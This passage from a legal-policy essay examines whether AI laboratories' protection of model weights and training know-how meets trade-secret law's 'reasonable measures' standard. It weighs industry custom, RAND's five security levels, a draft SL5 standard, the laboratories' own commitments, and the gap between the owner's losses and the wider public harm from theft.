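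This protection does not help a startup with thirty employees and a billion-dollar model. The model's value would justify the $5 million monitoring team, but the startup may not have the money. A court that considered only value would still require the team, while the Illinois courts that expect less of small companies might not. A fair compromise would be to expect the startup to rent security from a cloud provider, which can spread the cost over many customers.

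### Custom as a yardstick

A judge who cannot estimate what a protective measure would cost may ask what other companies do. Industry custom is convenient evidence because competitors have already weighed the costs with their own money at stake, but they may all have been careless.

Hand dealt with that problem in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a tugboat case in which only one towing line supplied its boats with radios. He conceded that in most cases "reasonable prudence is in fact common prudence", but wrote that an industry "never may set its own tests". If some in the industry have thought a device necessary, he added, a court may say that they were right and the others "too slack".

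The facts of the case were narrower than that last remark, which read alone would let the most cautious company in an industry set the standard for everyone. An adequate radio was cheap, reasonably reliable and a great protection. Hand also had unusually good evidence that one would have made a difference, because four other tows had taken shelter after hearing an earlier and milder forecast than the one the tugs missed.

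A defendant who cites the case against an AI laboratory should have to show the same things. If one developer has found an inexpensive way to block large transfers of data from the machines that hold its weights, a rival that did nothing looks careless. But a developer need not move its researchers into a windowless building with no internet connection just because a rival has done so.

### Outside guidance as a yardstick

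The best-known guidance on protecting weights comes from RAND (2024), a research organization that interviewed 32 specialists and described five security levels:

| Level | Whom it should usually stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies |
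| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Interfaces that make copying harder, an insider-threat program |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

RAND wrote that its levels were "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", so a laboratory does not act unreasonably just by failing to meet one. The specialists largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. Because they were so divided, a judge could hardly treat the upper levels as the legal minimum.

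SL2 does not cover insiders, who are the usual defendants in trade-secret cases and whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level. That weakens the case for treating SL2 as the minimum, although specialists agree on it and it consists mostly of industry best practice. SL3 is the first level aimed at insiders. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), no company met it in July 2025.

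If SL3 were the legal test, every leading developer would have failed it in mid-2025. Hand's reasoning allows for a whole industry to fail, but SL3 combines dozens of measures with very different costs, so a court would do better to assess each one separately. A laboratory would have trouble justifying a decision to let hundreds of employees download the weights, and much less trouble justifying a failure to sweep its premises for hidden devices.

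RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the framework to training know-how. The paper calls the framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive" and leaves each organization to decide which insights deserve which of the five levels. The two lowest levels match practices that most leading developers may already follow. The third, which the paper considers probably achievable within an ordinary company, adds formal classification of information and a program against insider threats. The top two could mean separate secure facilities and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

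Those limits would be more burdensome for know-how than for weights, because know-how is in conversations and people's heads as well as on servers. So a training recipe could justify less protection than the weights even if it were worth as much.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the newest guidance, is more demanding. Its first draft, published in March, would require developers to isolate the networks they use to develop and train models from all outside networks. The standard is meant to stop operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Its acknowledgments list OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief as contributors, which a defendant might cite to argue that both companies knew what good security required.

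The draft says that a contributor does not necessarily endorse its contents, that some requirements depart significantly from current practice, and that it is meant to make this level of security possible by 2028 or 2029. A laboratory without such a network in 2026 is in the same position as everyone else. The question may be harder in 2029, because the necessary buildings and chips take years to prepare and a laboratory that never started could not catch up quickly.

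Opposing lawyers would also ask who wrote the guidance. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) discloses that some of its recommendations could expand the market for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments to AI laboratories and employs several of the paper's authors. One of Irregular's founders also helped write RAND's 2024 report. These ties do not make the advice wrong, and RAND had independent reviewers check the 2026 agenda, but a jury could reasonably ask whether a security vendor would ever recommend less security.

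### A laboratory's own commitments

Several developers have published policies that tie their security to how dangerous their models are. RAND gives Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from 2023, as examples. If a developer misses such a commitment and its weights are then stolen, the thief's lawyers will probably cite the commitment in court to argue that the developer's security measures were not reasonable.

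They would have a good argument, because a commitment shows what this company thought worthwhile for its own models, not just what was customary at other companies. The company could not say it was unaware of the measure, and would find it harder to claim that the measure cost too much. A court might also compare it to employers whose written policies nobody followed.

The laboratory's best reply is that it promised more security than its own losses would justify because it wanted to protect the public. Missing that higher target does not show that it fell below the lower standard in trade-secret law. If courts treated every ambitious promise as a legal minimum, lawyers would tell laboratories to promise less, and the public would lose the benefit of commitments that companies mostly keep.

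The reply works only for expensive measures. A laboratory that promised to isolate its weights by June and finished in September has probably not been unreasonable. But one that promised to review its access logs every week and never opened them has neglected something it should have done even without the promise. Recording the delay, explaining it and putting an interim safeguard in place would also help the late laboratory, since German courts, at least, have been hard on companies that knew of a gap and left it open.

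### Admitting that a state could succeed

A laboratory may also say publicly that its security would not stop a determined government. After that, it can no longer argue that such an attack was unanticipated. A defendant would add that the laboratory knew its measures were inadequate and carried on regardless.

That second step does not follow. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. A laboratory that says the same about itself is describing the limits of the available technology. An owner may foresee an attack and still have no reasonable way to prevent it. The statement also helps the laboratory a little, because it is evidence that somebody assessed the risk.

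Admitting that any researcher could walk out with the weights would be far more damaging, because affordable measures exist against employees and an employee is the likelier defendant. The wording also matters, because a developer that says "we have not got to this yet" still has to explain why, whereas "we cannot stop this at a cost we could bear" already gives a reason.

### Reasonable for the owner, unsafe for others

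A laboratory can meet the legal standard and still be dangerously easy to steal from, because the cost-benefit test includes only the owner's potential losses. It excludes, for example, the losses of hospitals and banks that a thief might attack using a stolen model that is good at hacking.

In the earlier example, isolating the weights cost the developer $60 million a year and prevented only $5 million in expected losses, so the law did not require it. Suppose a theft would also do $20 billion of harm to other people. Isolation cuts the yearly risk of theft by half a percentage point, so it would save them an average of $100 million a year. The total savings to society would be $105 million a year, against a cost of $60 million, but the developer would still save only $5 million. With these numbers, isolation is worthwhile for society once the harm to others exceeds $11 billion.

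The same test tends to require too much security for an ordinary industrial process, because a rival gains part of what the owner loses, but it can require too little for a dangerous model.

As a model ages and its commercial value falls, its owner may reasonably spend less on guarding it, but its usefulness to a criminal does not fall at the same rate. The owner may also give up the secret by publishing the weights, and trade-secret law then does not restrict who can download them.

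A court could try to close the gap by counting harm to the public when it decides what was reasonable, at least under statutes that refer to "the circumstances". But an owner who fails the test only loses its claim against the thief; it pays no fine and owes the public nothing. Raising the standard for dangerous models would therefore, perversely, make it easier for the people who steal them to win in court. The thieves a government most wants to stop might never appear in court anyway.

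In 2024, RAND considered it reasonable for companies to set their own security goals when mainly their own money is at stake, but saw a problem when a failure would affect society broadly. Gekker and colleagues propose public investment in security that individual companies cannot justify commercially, and government sharing of classified threat information. Regulation could require the same measures directly. Either approach would shift the cost of protecting the public away from the thief's victim, or at least would not reward the thief when the victim's security falls short.
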